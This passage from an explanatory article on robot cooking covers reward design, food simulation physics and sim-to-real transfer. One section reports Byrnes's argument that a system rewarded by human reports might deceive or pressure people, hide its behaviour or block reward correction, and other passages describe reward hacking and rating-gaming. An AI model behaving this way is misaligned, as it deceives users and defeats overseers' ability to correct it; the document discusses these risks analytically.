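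Chen and colleagues compared their method, RoboLongR, with ReWiND on a real robot arm in four tasks: storing an object in a drawer, wiping a board, tidying cups into a basket and building a small arch. For each task, both methods used ten demonstrations and the same amount of practice. A person who didn't know which method had trained the robot judged the videos. RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10 of 40. The 95% intervals, 42% to 72% and 14% to 40%, don't overlap, so the overall difference is probably real. The differences on individual tasks are much less certain because each method had only ten trials per task.

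RoboLongR's reward also has a flaw like the one in the egg-lifting example. The robot receives the model's progress score at every step, and the episode ends when the robot succeeds. Suppose finishing now would earn one last reward of 1. Keeping the task almost finished, at a score of 0.9, for another 100 steps would earn about 57 with the published discount factor of 0.99. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can favour long, unfinished attempts. Their robots often finished anyway, perhaps because they started from demonstrations of finished tasks. The correction can also do harm because it lowers the scores across a whole attempt, including the steps that went well.

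Other researchers are trying to make reward models harder to fool. According to Chen and colleagues, RARM, another 2026 system, uses the reward model's confidence to limit the influence of unreliable scores. This could help when the model assigns low confidence to a wrong score, but not when it assigns high confidence.

### Asking about what the reward left open

A robot can also treat the reward it receives as an incomplete description of what people want, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed. A designer chooses a reward with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what people want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others. The method assumes that the designer is more likely to choose a reward if a robot following it would behave well in the situations they had in mind, then works backwards to find all the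 true preferences that could explain the choice.

In their main example, the designer has only grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later comes across lava. The reward has no penalty for lava because the designer had no reason to add one, so the robot considers the possibility that lava is very bad and goes around it. Similarly, someone who wrote a reward for cooking eggs in a cast-iron pan wouldn't have thought about scratching a non-stick one. A cautious robot would keep its metal spatula off the coating if it could recognise that the coating was new. But it might also avoid harmless novelties, such as an unfamiliar brand of butter.

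Asking a person can resolve the uncertainty. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee across a table. The person may carefully keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The software uses variation in the demonstrations to work out which features the person neglected. It discards what the demonstrations implied about those features and asks the person about them instead.

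Each question shows two simulated movements, A and B, and asks which is better. The software assumes that people usually choose the one with the higher reward but sometimes make mistakes:

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, a person picks A about 73% of the time. The software chooses the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. In one version, it also specifies which feature the person should focus on.

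In simulation, Merker and colleagues' method recovered 13% more of the true reward than a standard method after five questions. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where a robot carried a utensil near a stove and a person. In a study with 12 participants, the better questions and the explanations both helped significantly. However, the researchers told the system which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the study didn't test whether the system could identify that feature itself.

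With explanations, performance in some simulated tests rose quickly at first and then declined, because answers about one feature don't show how much it matters compared with the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the feature.

An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers carry at most ten bits. That may be enough to learn how far to keep a knife from a cat, one of Merker and colleagues' examples with a real robot arm, but it is very little for a whole set of preferences about dinner. The method also needs a list of features to ask about. People can't judge the taste of simulated eggs, although they can compare simulated movements on a screen.

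People can convey more in a sentence than by choosing between two videos. In *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, people watch a simulated robot and say in their own words what it should do differently. Language models interpret the comment, plan the stages of the task and write new reward code, and the robot trains again. Across 116 requests, mostly about moving balls, blocks and other objects, the trained policies succeeded 87% of the time on average, and the researchers report 86% satisfaction among the people who made the requests.

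When Srivastava and colleagues removed the step that interprets the comment, policies sometimes had a higher success rate but satisfied people less. Without that step, the language model often made only small changes to the old reward, which was already easy to learn, so the robot succeeded at something the person hadn't asked for. A diner could tell such a system to make the yolk runnier next time, but the new reward code would still need some way to measure the yolk.

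### Judging the plan or eating the cake

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. If an expert instead judges each action before anyone has seen its results, they argue, the system can't discover good ideas that the expert underrates. In one of their examples, a person eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty. They expect such reports to lead to better recipes than an expert's opinion of the recipe would.

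The cookie project gives this argument some support. Google's chefs in California could edit or veto recipes before baking. They did most of their editing early on and later became more willing to bake the software's unusual suggestions. Cayenne pepper might never have reached the tasters in Pittsburgh if the recipes had needed an expert's approval.

Reports from people who have eaten the food are scarce. Silver and Sutton suggest combining a small amount of human feedback with many measurements from the environment that are easier to collect. A network would learn from the feedback which measurements matter to the user. For an egg, it might use the cooking time, the pan temperature and the colour of the white, and adjust their weights after each breakfast. This could make ten ratings much more useful, but only if the measurements capture what the diner cares about.

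Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that rewards based on consequences don't solve the problem of what a powerful system would end up trying to do. A system rewarded when a person gives a good report has a reason to get that report by any means, including deceiving or pressuring the person. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and adjust the reward. Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to hide its behaviour or prevent the adjustment.

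Much of the disagreement is about whether people can keep correcting a reward as the system learning from it becomes more capable. As with hand-written rewards, correction is a reasonable plan for a robot arm fixed to a kitchen counter, where people can see its mistakes and retrain it. But success there is weak evidence that correction would work for systems that understand how people evaluate them and can influence the result. Even a kitchen robot, if it could talk to diners, could raise its ratings without cooking better, for example by asking for a score only when they seemed pleased.

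## Why is cooking hard to simulate?

A simulator could supply the thousands of attempts that a learning robot needs, if simulated food behaved enough like real food. Rigid objects are fairly easy to simulate because they keep their shape and can each be described with a few numbers. Food is harder because it changes as the robot works on it. An egg turns from a liquid into a solid, and a carrot becomes two objects at the first cut and soon twenty.

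Physicists understand most of the processes involved in cooking, but a simulator has to calculate many of them together, over several minutes, for food whose exact properties nobody has measured.

### What a simulator would have to calculate

| Process | Frying an egg | Slicing a carrot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | The spatula slides along the pan and under the white | The blade rubs against both cut faces |
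| Soft solids | The set white bends as it leaves the pan | The carrot gives a little before it splits |
| Fracture | The shell cracks, and the yolk may burst | A crack opens under the blade |
| Liquids | Oil and raw white spread over the pan | Juice wets the blade |
| Heat | Heat flows from the pan up through the egg | Hardly matters |
| Evaporation | Water boils off at the edges | Hardly matters |
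| Chemical change | The white turns firm and opaque, then brown | Hardly matters |

Temperature connects most of what happens to the egg. The heat equation describes how it changes:

$$\rho c\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot(k\,\nabla T) - \dot q$$

Here $T$ is the temperature at one point in the food, $\rho$ is the density, $c$ is the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, and $k$ is the conductivity, or how easily heat passes through the food. The term $\nabla\cdot(k\,\nabla T)$ is the heat flowing in from warmer surroundings minus the heat flowing out to cooler ones, and $\dot q$ is the heat that evaporating water takes away. *Differentiable Multiphysics Co-Optimization via Implicit Neural Representations* (Zobeiry, 2026) solves an equation of this form for a hamburger on a hot plate, with an extra term for the heat that moves with the meat as it shrinks.

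A computer solves the equation by dividing the food into small cells. Picture the egg as a stack of thin layers and ignore evaporation. In each time step, the temperature of layer $i$ changes by

$$\Delta T_i = \frac{\alpha\,\Delta t}{\Delta x^2}\,\big(T_{i-1} - 2T_i + T_{i+1}\big)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step, $\Delta x$ is the thickness of a layer, and $\alpha = k/(\rho c)$ is the *thermal diffusivity*, which measures how fast temperature differences even out. Most food is largely water. Water at 20 degrees has an $\alpha$ of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ m²/s. With layers of 1 mm and steps of one second, the fraction in front of the bracket is 0.14. A layer at 20 degrees, with a layer at 60 below it and one at 20 above, then warms by 0.14 × 40 = 5.6 degrees in a second.

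This calculation is easy by itself, but in a pan the heat flow depends on the contact between egg and metal, which keeps changing. Zobeiry's model multiplies the temperature difference between plate and meat by a coefficient of 340 watts per square metre per degree for dry contact, 650 for wet contact, and 150 when a layer of steam separates them. Suppose an egg covers 100 square centimetres of a pan at 200 degrees, and its underside is at 80 degrees. With those coefficients, it would receive 780 watts through wet contact but only 180 through steam. A robot that presses the egg down with a spatula therefore changes how fast the egg cooks.

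Evaporation also limits how hot food gets. Turning a gram of water into steam takes about nine times as much energy as warming it from 20 to 80 degrees. A wet surface stays close to the boiling point until it dries, which is too cool to brown, since browning in the hamburger model starts at 140 degrees. A simulator that ignored evaporation would brown the food much too early.

Heat changes how food moves, too. Raw egg white runs around a spatula, but cooked white can rest on top of it. *A Thermomechanical Material Point Method for Baking and Cooking* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2019) makes the thickness and strength of a batter depend on its temperature. Once the batter is hot enough for its starch to set, the software fixes those properties, so a cake doesn't turn back into batter as it cools. The paper also compares its method with an earlier one. The earlier method left out the chemical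 reaction that releases gas, so its simulated cookies had flat or dented tops. It also lacked a proper model of thick, slow-flowing batter, so a pancake spread uncontrollably across the pan.

Colour matters as well if the robot uses a camera. A policy that learns to judge an egg by its appearance needs simulated egg white that turns opaque at the right time and browns at the edges first. The simulator therefore needs the right temperature at every point on the surface and a rule for turning temperature and time into colour.

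### Slow heat and fast forces

Heat takes a time of roughly

$$t \approx \frac{L^2}{\alpha}$$

to spread through a thickness $L$. More precisely, if one side of a thick piece of food suddenly becomes hot, a point at depth $L$ has made about half of its temperature rise after this time. For 10 mm of food, the formula gives 0.01² / (1.4 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 710 seconds, or about 12 minutes. For a layer of egg white 5 mm thick it gives three minutes.

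Cooking time increases with the square of thickness, so a piece that is 20% thicker takes 44% longer (1.2² = 1.44). Zobeiry's results illustrate how much thickness matters. The software could change the shape, thickness, fat content, plate temperature and cooking time of a refrigerated quarter-pound hamburger. It thinned the patty from 25 mm to 17.9 mm and shortened the cooking time from 480 seconds to 336.

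A simulator that models only heat can take long time steps, up to a limit. For layers of 1 mm, the layer formula stays stable up to about 3.6 seconds. With steps of ten seconds, the fraction in the formula becomes 1.4, and the layer at 20 degrees jumps to 76, hotter than either of its neighbours. Zobeiry uses steps of two seconds and a grid of 125,000 cells, so eight minutes on the hot plate take only 240 steps.

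Simulating forces requires far shorter time steps. A push on one side of a piece of food travels through it as a wave, and many simulators become unstable if the wave crosses more than about one cell in a single step. In a food as dense as water with a stiffness of one megapascal, the wave moves at about 32 metres a second and crosses a 1 mm cell in 0.03 milliseconds. *DiSECt* (Heiden, Macklin and colleagues, 2022), a simulator of robotic cutting, uses steps of 0.01 milliseconds so that it can handle stiff foods such as apples and potatoes.

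Simulating ten minutes of cooking in steps of 0.1 milliseconds takes six million steps. DiSECt needs about 0.3 milliseconds of computing per step on a 2018 graphics card, for one knife and one piece of fruit. At that speed, the ten minutes of cooking would take half an hour to simulate, and a million such episodes would take 57 years on one card. Newer chips are much faster, and a company can run thousands of them at once, so this isn't an absolute barrier. But this kitchen would need 10,000 steps for each simulated second, while the soccer robots that practised in 4,096 simulated copies needed only 120.

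The computation required grows quickly with more detail. Halving the width of the cells gives eight times as many of them. It also halves the time a wave takes to cross each cell, so the simulator needs twice as many time steps and 16 times as much computation overall.

A simulator can save time by using short steps only while something is moving. Suppose the robot touches the egg for 20 seconds out of three minutes. Those 20 seconds take 200,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the remaining 160 seconds take 80 steps of two seconds each. Using short steps throughout would take 1.8 million steps. But this saves little time with scrambled eggs or a stir-fry, because the robot keeps the food moving nearly all the time.

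### No two eggs are the same

Somebody has to supply the simulator with the thickness, water content, stiffness and starting temperature of the particular piece of food in the pan, and a faster computer can't make up for wrong values. These inputs can matter as much as anything the simulator calculates. In Zobeiry's optimised recipes, a frozen patty needed 491 seconds and a refrigerated one of almost the same thickness needed 336. A robot that treated the frozen patty as refrigerated would take it off the heat more than two and a half minutes early.

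A food's mechanical properties are harder to measure than its temperature. *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Material Estimation in Food Fracture Simulation* (Ramlal, Chen and Zelek, 2026) simulates the peeling of an orange. The simulator needs nine numbers, including the stiffness of the fruit, the strength of the fibres in its skin, and how easily the skin and flesh tear. These numbers are difficult to measure directly and depend on the orange's variety and ripeness. The researchers allowed stiffness values from 50 to 8,000 pascals. Different values visibly change how the simulated peel comes away.

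Ramlal and colleagues worked backwards from a description of how the peel came off to the nine numbers that would produce it. One run of the simulator takes 156 seconds, which is too slow for a search that needs thousands of runs. They therefore ran it 2,000 times, using 87 hours of computing, and trained a neural network on the results. Given the nine numbers, the network predicts 12 features of the outcome, such as how far the skin ends up from the flesh, in about 0.1 milliseconds.

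They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy that estimates the nine numbers for any orange after running the network eight times. To check the estimates, the researchers ran them through the full simulator. The average score was 0.642, where 1 would be a perfect match. On their scale, that corresponds to a typical error of about 15% of each feature's usual range. A longer search, with 540 predictions per orange, raised the score to 0.828, or an error of about 6%. The target oranges were also simulated. A real orange would probably be harder to match, because there may be no nine numbers that reproduce it exactly.

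The search did worse when it relied on less accurate prediction networks. It found numbers that scored well with those networks but badly in the full simulator. This is much like reward hacking, except that the optimiser exploits errors in an approximate simulator rather than in a reward.

A robot can measure some properties itself. In *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting* (2026), the robot makes a trial cut and uses the knife's movement and the force on the knife to choose between a serrated knife and a fruit knife. The right cutting motion also depends on the food. According to *Leveraging Multimodal Haptic Sensory Data for Robust Cutting* (2019), soft tofu needs a large downward movement with little sawing, while watermelon needs much more sawing and less downward movement.

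Trial cuts work on a cucumber because the robot can use what it learns from the first slice on the rest. A similar test doesn't work on an egg, because the egg is already cooked by the time the robot has measured how fast it cooks. Domain randomization avoids this measurement by training the policy on many simulated eggs with different properties, but someone still has to choose a realistic range for each property.

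### Simulated knives

In food preparation, detailed simulation has helped real robots most clearly with cutting. A single cut can take about a second, needs no heat, and produces forces that researchers can measure with a sensor and compare with the simulated ones.

In DiSECt, Heiden and colleagues represent a fruit as a mesh of small tetrahedra and specify in advance where the cut will go. Springs join the two sides of the planned cut. When the knife presses on a spring, the spring's stiffness $k$ falls to

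$$k' = k - \gamma F$$

where $F$ is the force and $\gamma$ sets how easily the material gives way. Once the stiffness reaches zero, the fruit has separated at that point. Because the springs weaken gradually, the software can calculate how a small change in any setting would change the force on the knife. It can then adjust hundreds of settings at once to match a measured cut.

DiSECt, a simulator for robotic cutting, takes 30 seconds to simulate one second of cutting. A commercial simulator used for comparison took more than 32 hours per cut on four processors. After calibration to recordings of real cuts, DiSECt's average error in the force on the knife was 0.25 newtons for an apple and 0.38 newtons for a potato.

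A simulation that fits the start of a cut well can still predict the rest badly. In one test, Heiden and colleagues fitted separate settings for each spring to the first 0.4 seconds of a cut, with an average error of 0.31 newtons. When they continued the simulation to 0.9 seconds, the error rose to 5.9 newtons. The knife hadn't reached the lower springs in the first 0.4 seconds, so the measurements contained no information about them. Using the same settings for all the springs fitted the start slightly less well but reduced the error over the whole cut to 4.8 newtons.

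They also transferred settings from one piece of food to another. In 12 of 16 cases, their method of matching springs by position was more accurate than using the average setting everywhere. Between two real apples, though, it was about five times as accurate as the average when transferring in one direction and about a fifth as accurate in the other.

The researchers then tried the simulator on a real robot arm. They scanned an apple, a peeled banana and a cucumber, and the arm cut straight down through each. They calibrated DiSECt to the measured forces and used it to search for a motion that would need less force. It found a slicing motion like the one people use. On the real arm, this motion reduced the average force by 43% to 47% and the peak force by 21% to 44%. However, the researchers had glued the fruit to the board and tested the motion on the same three fruits they had used for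 calibration. In a home kitchen, the food can roll away, and the simulator would not have been calibrated to it.

In *RoboNinja*, Xu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied how a robot can cut fruit with a hard core, such as avocados and mangos. The robot has to remove as much flesh as possible without seeing where the core is. In simulation, the software uses exact information about the core to improve each cutting path over 300 rounds, so that the robot removes more flesh, collides with the core less and uses less energy. A policy then learns to copy these paths from an estimate of the core's shape.

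When the real robot's knife hits something hard, the robot backs off, re-estimates the core's shape from all the collisions so far, and tries again with a wider margin. It detects collisions with a force sensor that costs less than $10. Xu and colleagues report that the skill worked on real objects without retraining, including some with unfamiliar cores and materials. This may be partly because the policy depends mainly on where the core is and doesn't need to predict exactly how soft the flesh will be.

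Newer work bases simulated cuts on a real one. In *DexNinja* (2026), a person steers the robot through one successful cut, and the software records the knife's path relative to the food. The software can then apply that path to other pieces of food in simulation to produce many practice runs.

Reinforcement learning may add little to simple cuts. In *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting*, the learned controller usually either pushed down as hard as it could or sawed at full speed, and the paper suggests that a fixed rule might be enough. But the reward mainly combined mechanical work with downward progress. It left out the quality of the cut, the peak force and how much the food deformed, so a robot could crush a tomato and still earn a good score. A more accurate physics simulation wouldn't fix that unless the designer also added those quantities to the reward.

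### Simulated ovens and hot plates

Ding and colleagues built their baking simulator for computer animation. It uses the *material point method*, which represents dough or batter as a large number of particles that carry mass, speed, temperature and water content. In each step, the software copies these values onto a fixed grid, calculates forces and heat flow there, and copies the results back to the particles. The method works well for pouring, tearing and squashing because the particles can move any distance.

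The table gives the average time that their computers took to produce one frame of animation.

| Scene | Particles | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Bread baking | 620,000 | 20 |
| Pancake | 1 million | 25 |
| One cookie | 1.2 million | 48 |
| Lava cake | 2 million | 145 |
| Muffins | 1.2 million | 150 |

The muffin and lava cake simulations ran on a computer with 12 processor threads, and the other scenes ran on one with 48. At 24 frames a second, one second of the pancake animation would take ten minutes to compute. If a robot needed 800 ten-second practice attempts, computing them would take about eight weeks. Graphics processors could shorten this considerably.

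The simulator can show bread rising and cracking, a marshmallow forming a crust around a molten centre, and a lava cake flowing when a knife opens it. But Ding and colleagues chose many of the settings for their visual effect, and they treat egg, flour, fat and sugar as a single material. They mention a 2017 particle method that produced convincing animations of cooking eggs. An animation can look right even if the food reaches each temperature at the wrong moment, and a robot that practised in such a simulation could learn to flip a pancake too early.

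The material point method also makes heating from a pan hard to simulate. *A Virtual Heat Flux Method* (2026) explains that the edge of the material rarely lines up with the fixed grid, which makes it difficult to apply the right amount of heat exactly at the surface. This matters for a fried egg because nearly all its heat enters through that surface.

Zobeiry's hamburger model involves different compromises. It works in physical units and tracks temperature, water, fat, shrinkage and the changing contact with the hot plate. Zobeiry adjusted the coefficients for liquid loss and contact until a standard patty came out well after eight minutes at 200 degrees. Its inside reached about 85 degrees, both surfaces browned, and it kept 71% of its liquid. Because Zobeiry tuned the coefficients to make that patty cook sensibly, the result doesn't test the model. Zobeiry presents the model as a demonstration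 of an optimisation method, not as a way to predict how real hamburgers cook.

The model doesn't simulate the meat being pushed, lifted or torn, so its solutions may not work in a real kitchen. In one experiment, the software could change only the outline of a thick frozen patty, with the cooking time and temperature fixed. It produced a ribbed shape with narrow slots that let heat reach the middle. A real patty of that shape might fall apart on the spatula. The simulated patty can't, because the software flips it by reversing its stored values from top to bottom.

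Simulating a spatula sliding under a half-set egg combines the problems that these two simulators handle separately. It requires modeling heat accurately enough to predict which parts of the egg have set, and mechanics accurately enough to predict whether those parts hold together.

### Kitchens that run on rules

Most simulated kitchens for robots use rules to change the food instead of doing these calculations. *VRKitchen* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2019) provides 16 virtual kitchens and 18 cooking activities, including roasting, peeling and blending. Bread changes colour in the oven, and a tomato turns into slices when the robot cuts it. In the peeling task, a piece of kiwi skin comes off when the peeler touches it at a suitable angle. The robot earns a reward for picking up the peeler and another for each piece of skin it removes.

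Rules like these are fast. In VRKitchen, an entire interaction takes about 0.07 seconds, including the camera image. But when the virtual hand closes near an object, the software attaches the object to the hand and turns off the object's physics. A robot can learn where to move a knife this way, but not how to grip it or how hard to push.

BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities, runs in the OmniGibson simulator, which defines "cooked" by the highest temperature an object has reached. OmniGibson also has recipe rules, which replace a group of ingredients with the finished dish when the right conditions hold. A robot can therefore make a simulated sauce by putting the right ingredients in the right container and heating them, even if it stirs too poorly to keep a real sauce from sticking and burning.

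In the grill task from *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), a piece of meat counts as cooked if it is inside the grill when the robot closes the lid and the lid later opens. To pass, the robot must cook every raw piece once, never cook a piece twice, and never put raw meat on the serving plate. The software checks this from the list of completed actions. It doesn't use temperature or require a minimum cooking time, so a robot could close the lid, open it immediately and serve the meat.

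This rule is reasonable because the researchers wanted to test how a robot changes its plans when it discovers something unexpected. In some versions of the task, the robot opens the grill, finds meat that is already cooked, and has to take it out before closing the lid on the raw pieces. The language model that made the plans succeeded in 22% of grill trials without examples, and in 88% when its instructions included three worked examples of similar ordering problems from other scenes. Simulating heat more accurately would have slowed these trials without making them a better test of planning.

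A robot can learn from rules of this kind to fetch the egg, put the pan on the stove before turning on the heat, keep track of which food is still raw, and turn the stove off afterwards. These skills make up a large part of preparing a meal, and they depend on order, location and memory, all of which the rules can represent.

Skills that depend on the condition of the food are harder to learn in a simplified simulation. If every simulated egg becomes cooked at the same moment, the robot can do well by learning a fixed waiting time, which will be wrong for a thicker or colder egg. If the egg's appearance changes all at once, nothing trains the robot to watch for the white gradually turning opaque. And if the egg is a solid object that never sticks or tears, almost any way of getting the spatula under it will work in simulation.

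Adding a little physics could help with timing and would take very little computation. A simulator could track ten temperatures, one for each 1 mm layer in a column through the middle of the egg. With one update per second, a three-minute egg takes 180 updates. Unlike a single temperature, the column can represent firm white beneath a runny yolk. A robot could practise on simulated eggs of different thicknesses and starting temperatures and learn to leave some in the pan for longer, as long as its sensors gave it some indication of which eggs those were. It would still need another way to learn to lift the egg, because the column doesn't model sticking to the pan.

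## When does a skill learned in simulation work on a real robot?

Robots have learned to walk over rough ground and screw in lightbulbs by practising in simulators that were all inaccurate in some way. A skill transfers to the real world if the policy works despite those inaccuracies. Engineers can make the simulator more accurate, train a policy that tolerates the errors, or do both.

### Cameras, motors and contact

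Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the sim-to-real gap into perception, dynamics (which includes contact), actuation and system design. For a robot at a stove, most of the gap comes from its sensors, its body and its contact with objects.

Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and the distortion from fast movement. Real depth cameras, which measure distance, leave gaps at the edges of objects and make errors that depend on the surface, but many simulators only add random noise of a fixed size. Researchers often train on depth images because colour images are harder to simulate realistically. For frying an egg, depth images would leave out important information, because the white changes colour as it sets but hardly changes shape.

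Most simulators assume that motors carry out commands instantly and exactly. Real motors lag, their gears have some play, and the manufacturer's electronics may filter the commands in ways the buyer can't inspect. The robot's hardware causes these errors whatever dish it is cooking, so engineers can measure them once and use the results for many tasks until the parts wear.

Contact is harder to measure because it depends on what the robot touches. Real surfaces deform, friction changes with speed, and an object can stick, slip and come loose within a second. Simulators save time by approximating these effects with a few contact points and simple springs, which can produce unstable grasps and forces that don't exist. These errors can matter in tasks such as sliding a spatula under an egg, which consists almost entirely of contact.

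Moving slowly makes errors in the motors and the physics matter less, and Aljalbout and colleagues list it as a practical remedy. It would help a robot put away plates, but it would help less with frying an egg, because the egg keeps cooking while the robot moves.

### Measuring the real robot

To make a simulator more accurate, engineers can record what a real robot does, replay the same commands in simulation and compare the results. Aljalbout and colleagues define the *replay error* as

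$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \rVert^2$$

where $s_t^{\text{sim}}$ and $s_t^{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real states at step $t$. Engineers then look for the settings that make the error smallest, which they call *system identification*.

*Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (Lin, Sachdev and colleagues, 2025) automated this search for a humanoid robot with two multi-fingered hands. (This is a different group from the one that taught a robot to peel fruit.) Their software creates many simulated robots with random settings for properties such as joint stiffness, damping and link mass. The real robot runs a set of movements once, all the simulated robots run the same movements, and the software keeps the settings of the simulated robot whose tracking errors best match the real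 robot's. The search takes less than four minutes.

To test whether the match mattered, they trained ten policies with the best settings, ten with middling ones and ten with the worst, and tried each one on the real robot. Eight policies trained with the best settings grasped the object, compared with three trained with the middling settings and none trained with the worst. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 49% to 94% with the best settings and 0% to 28% with the worst, so the success rates for these two groups almost certainly differ.

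Different combinations of physical properties can produce the same measurement. A 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.2 and a 0.5 kg block with a coefficient of 0.4 both need a push of about 2 newtons to keep sliding. A robot that only measures this push can't tell the blocks apart, and a simulator with the wrong pair of values would reproduce the push but miscalculate the force needed to lift the block. Some methods therefore estimate a range of plausible simulator settings instead of a single best one.

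If the simulator's equations are wrong, adjusting its settings won't make it match reality. Engineers can instead train a network to predict the difference between simulated and real results, and add its output to the simulator's. Aljalbout and colleagues cite examples for fast-flying drones and soft robot arms. Doing the same for eggs would require recordings of many real eggs, including their internal temperatures.

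### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomization accepts that nobody knows the right settings. The software draws new settings $e$ for each episode from a distribution $p(e)$, and training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p(e)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\, f_{\text{sim}}(\cdot,\cdot,e)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

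The inner average covers the episodes that policy $\pi$ produces in one simulator, and the outer average covers all the simulators. The simulator settings can include friction, mass, lighting, camera position and delays.

Suppose a robot can lift an egg with a quick flick or a slow scrape, and an invented simulator gives these success rates:

| Movement | Egg barely sticks | Sticks a little | Sticks badly | Average |
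|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick flick | 100% | 60% | 0% | 53% |
| Slow scrape | 90% | 85% | 70% | 82% |

A robot that trains only on eggs that barely stick learns to flick. If all three conditions are equally common in training, it learns to scrape, which is safer when nobody knows how the real egg will behave. But the result also depends on how often each condition comes up. If 98% of the training eggs barely stick and the other two conditions make up 1% each, the flick averages 98.6% and the scrape 89.8%, so the robot learns to flick.

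A policy with memory can do better than either movement alone, because it can nudge the egg and use the response to select between them. Randomization makes this useful to learn, since the right movement changes from episode to episode.

The method can fail when no simulator in the distribution reproduces the real effect or, in Liu's notation, when there is no $e$ for which $f_{\text{sim}}$ matches $f_{\text{real}}$. For example, a simulator might give each egg a stickiness that stays fixed for the whole episode, but a real egg's stickiness changes as it cooks. Widening the range of fixed values never produces an egg whose stickiness changes. It may also teach the robot to nudge the egg once at the start and rely on the result, because stickiness never changed within a training episode.

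Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, give a simpler example. A robot arm has to reach a lightbulb, but the simulator leaves out a barrier that blocks the direct route. Reinforcement learning in the simulator finds the direct route, and the real arm hits the barrier. Varying friction or mass in the simulator would not prevent this, because the barrier would still be missing.

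A skill can still work on a real robot when the simulator leaves out an effect. Lin and colleagues trained their robot on cylinders, cubes and spheres, and it could then pick up a variety of unfamiliar objects. The simulator didn't need to contain those objects, as long as the variation in training produced similar enough contacts. Random pushes during training can also stand in for disturbances that nobody modelled. Training might cover changing stickiness if the designer varied it during an episode, but the designer would first have to know that stickiness changes.

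### Using exact facts during training only

A simulator's privileged state can speed up training even though the real robot will never have it. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe one common method, applied to walking robots. A *teacher* policy learns by reinforcement learning with access to nearly everything in the simulator, including friction, terrain and contacts. A *student* policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only a recent history of joint angles and motion-sensor readings. A slippery floor changes how the legs move, so this history contains clues about the friction.

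Another method trains only one policy. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value of each state. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so the critic can receive privileged state while the policy receives only what real sensors would provide. Yu and colleagues found that this sped up learning and raised the final success rate in simulation.

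Neither method helps with facts that the robot's observations don't reflect. Suppose a teacher that has the yolk's exact temperature takes a warm egg off the heat after 150 seconds and a cold one after 200. If the two eggs look and feel the same to the student, and it is trained to minimise squared error, it learns to wait 175 seconds, which is wrong for both. A better teacher would not solve this problem, but adding a thermometer reading from before the egg went into the pan would.

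### Why walking came first

A typical walking reward scores how closely the robot's velocity $v$ matches the velocity $v^*$ that somebody has asked for:

$$r = e^{-\lVert v - v^* \rVert^2 / \sigma} - \text{penalties}$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.25, a robot that should move at 1 metre per second but moves at 0.8 earns a reward of about 0.85 before penalties. Aljalbout and colleagues note that designers commonly penalise large or jerky actions, which also helps with transfer because real motors handle smooth commands better.

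Lin and colleagues point out that many useful walking tasks are variations on this one reward, whereas handling objects requires a new reward for each task. Every term in the formula describes the robot's own motion. The ground usually stays solid, and the simulator mostly has to model the robot's body accurately, which the robot's makers know well.

In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA trained a four-legged robot in thousands of parallel simulations. It learned to walk on flat ground in less than four minutes and on rough ground in 20. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Lee (2026) writes that the start-up Figure later collected years of simulated practice for a humanoid in a few hours, and reported that the real robot could then walk without any adjustments. Lee adds that the strategy works less well for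 many other tasks.

In TWIML AI's podcast episode *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), Rudin, who now runs Flexion Robotics, argues that even walking is still far from solved and that transfer gets much harder once the robot relies on cameras. More ambitious movements also bring back the problem of reward design. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues trained robots on tasks such as throwing a ball as far as possible. They note that rewards for such tasks are prone to reward hacking and give the robot little guidance on where to start.

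### Hands that learned in simulation

OpenAI showed in 2018 that domain randomization could work for a robot hand. The hand had to turn a block in its palm to a series of target orientations. At each step, the reward was the decrease in the angle between the block and its target, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. As in potential-based shaping, the robot lost the reward for any progress it undid. The real hand reached a median of 13 targets in a row after training with randomization and 0 without it.

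A year later, the same hand turned the faces of a Rubik's cube while a conventional program chose the moves. It solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones. Training started with easy simulated physics, and the software automatically widened the range of conditions as the policy improved.

Lin and colleagues gave their humanoid three tasks: grasping an object and moving it to a target, lifting a box with both hands, and passing a block from one hand to the other. They built each reward from *contact goals* and *object goals*. For the handover, one hand touches the block, the block moves to a place near the other hand, the other hand touches it, and the block moves to its final position. Virtual stickers on the object mark good places to touch. Each fingertip earns

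$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha d}$$

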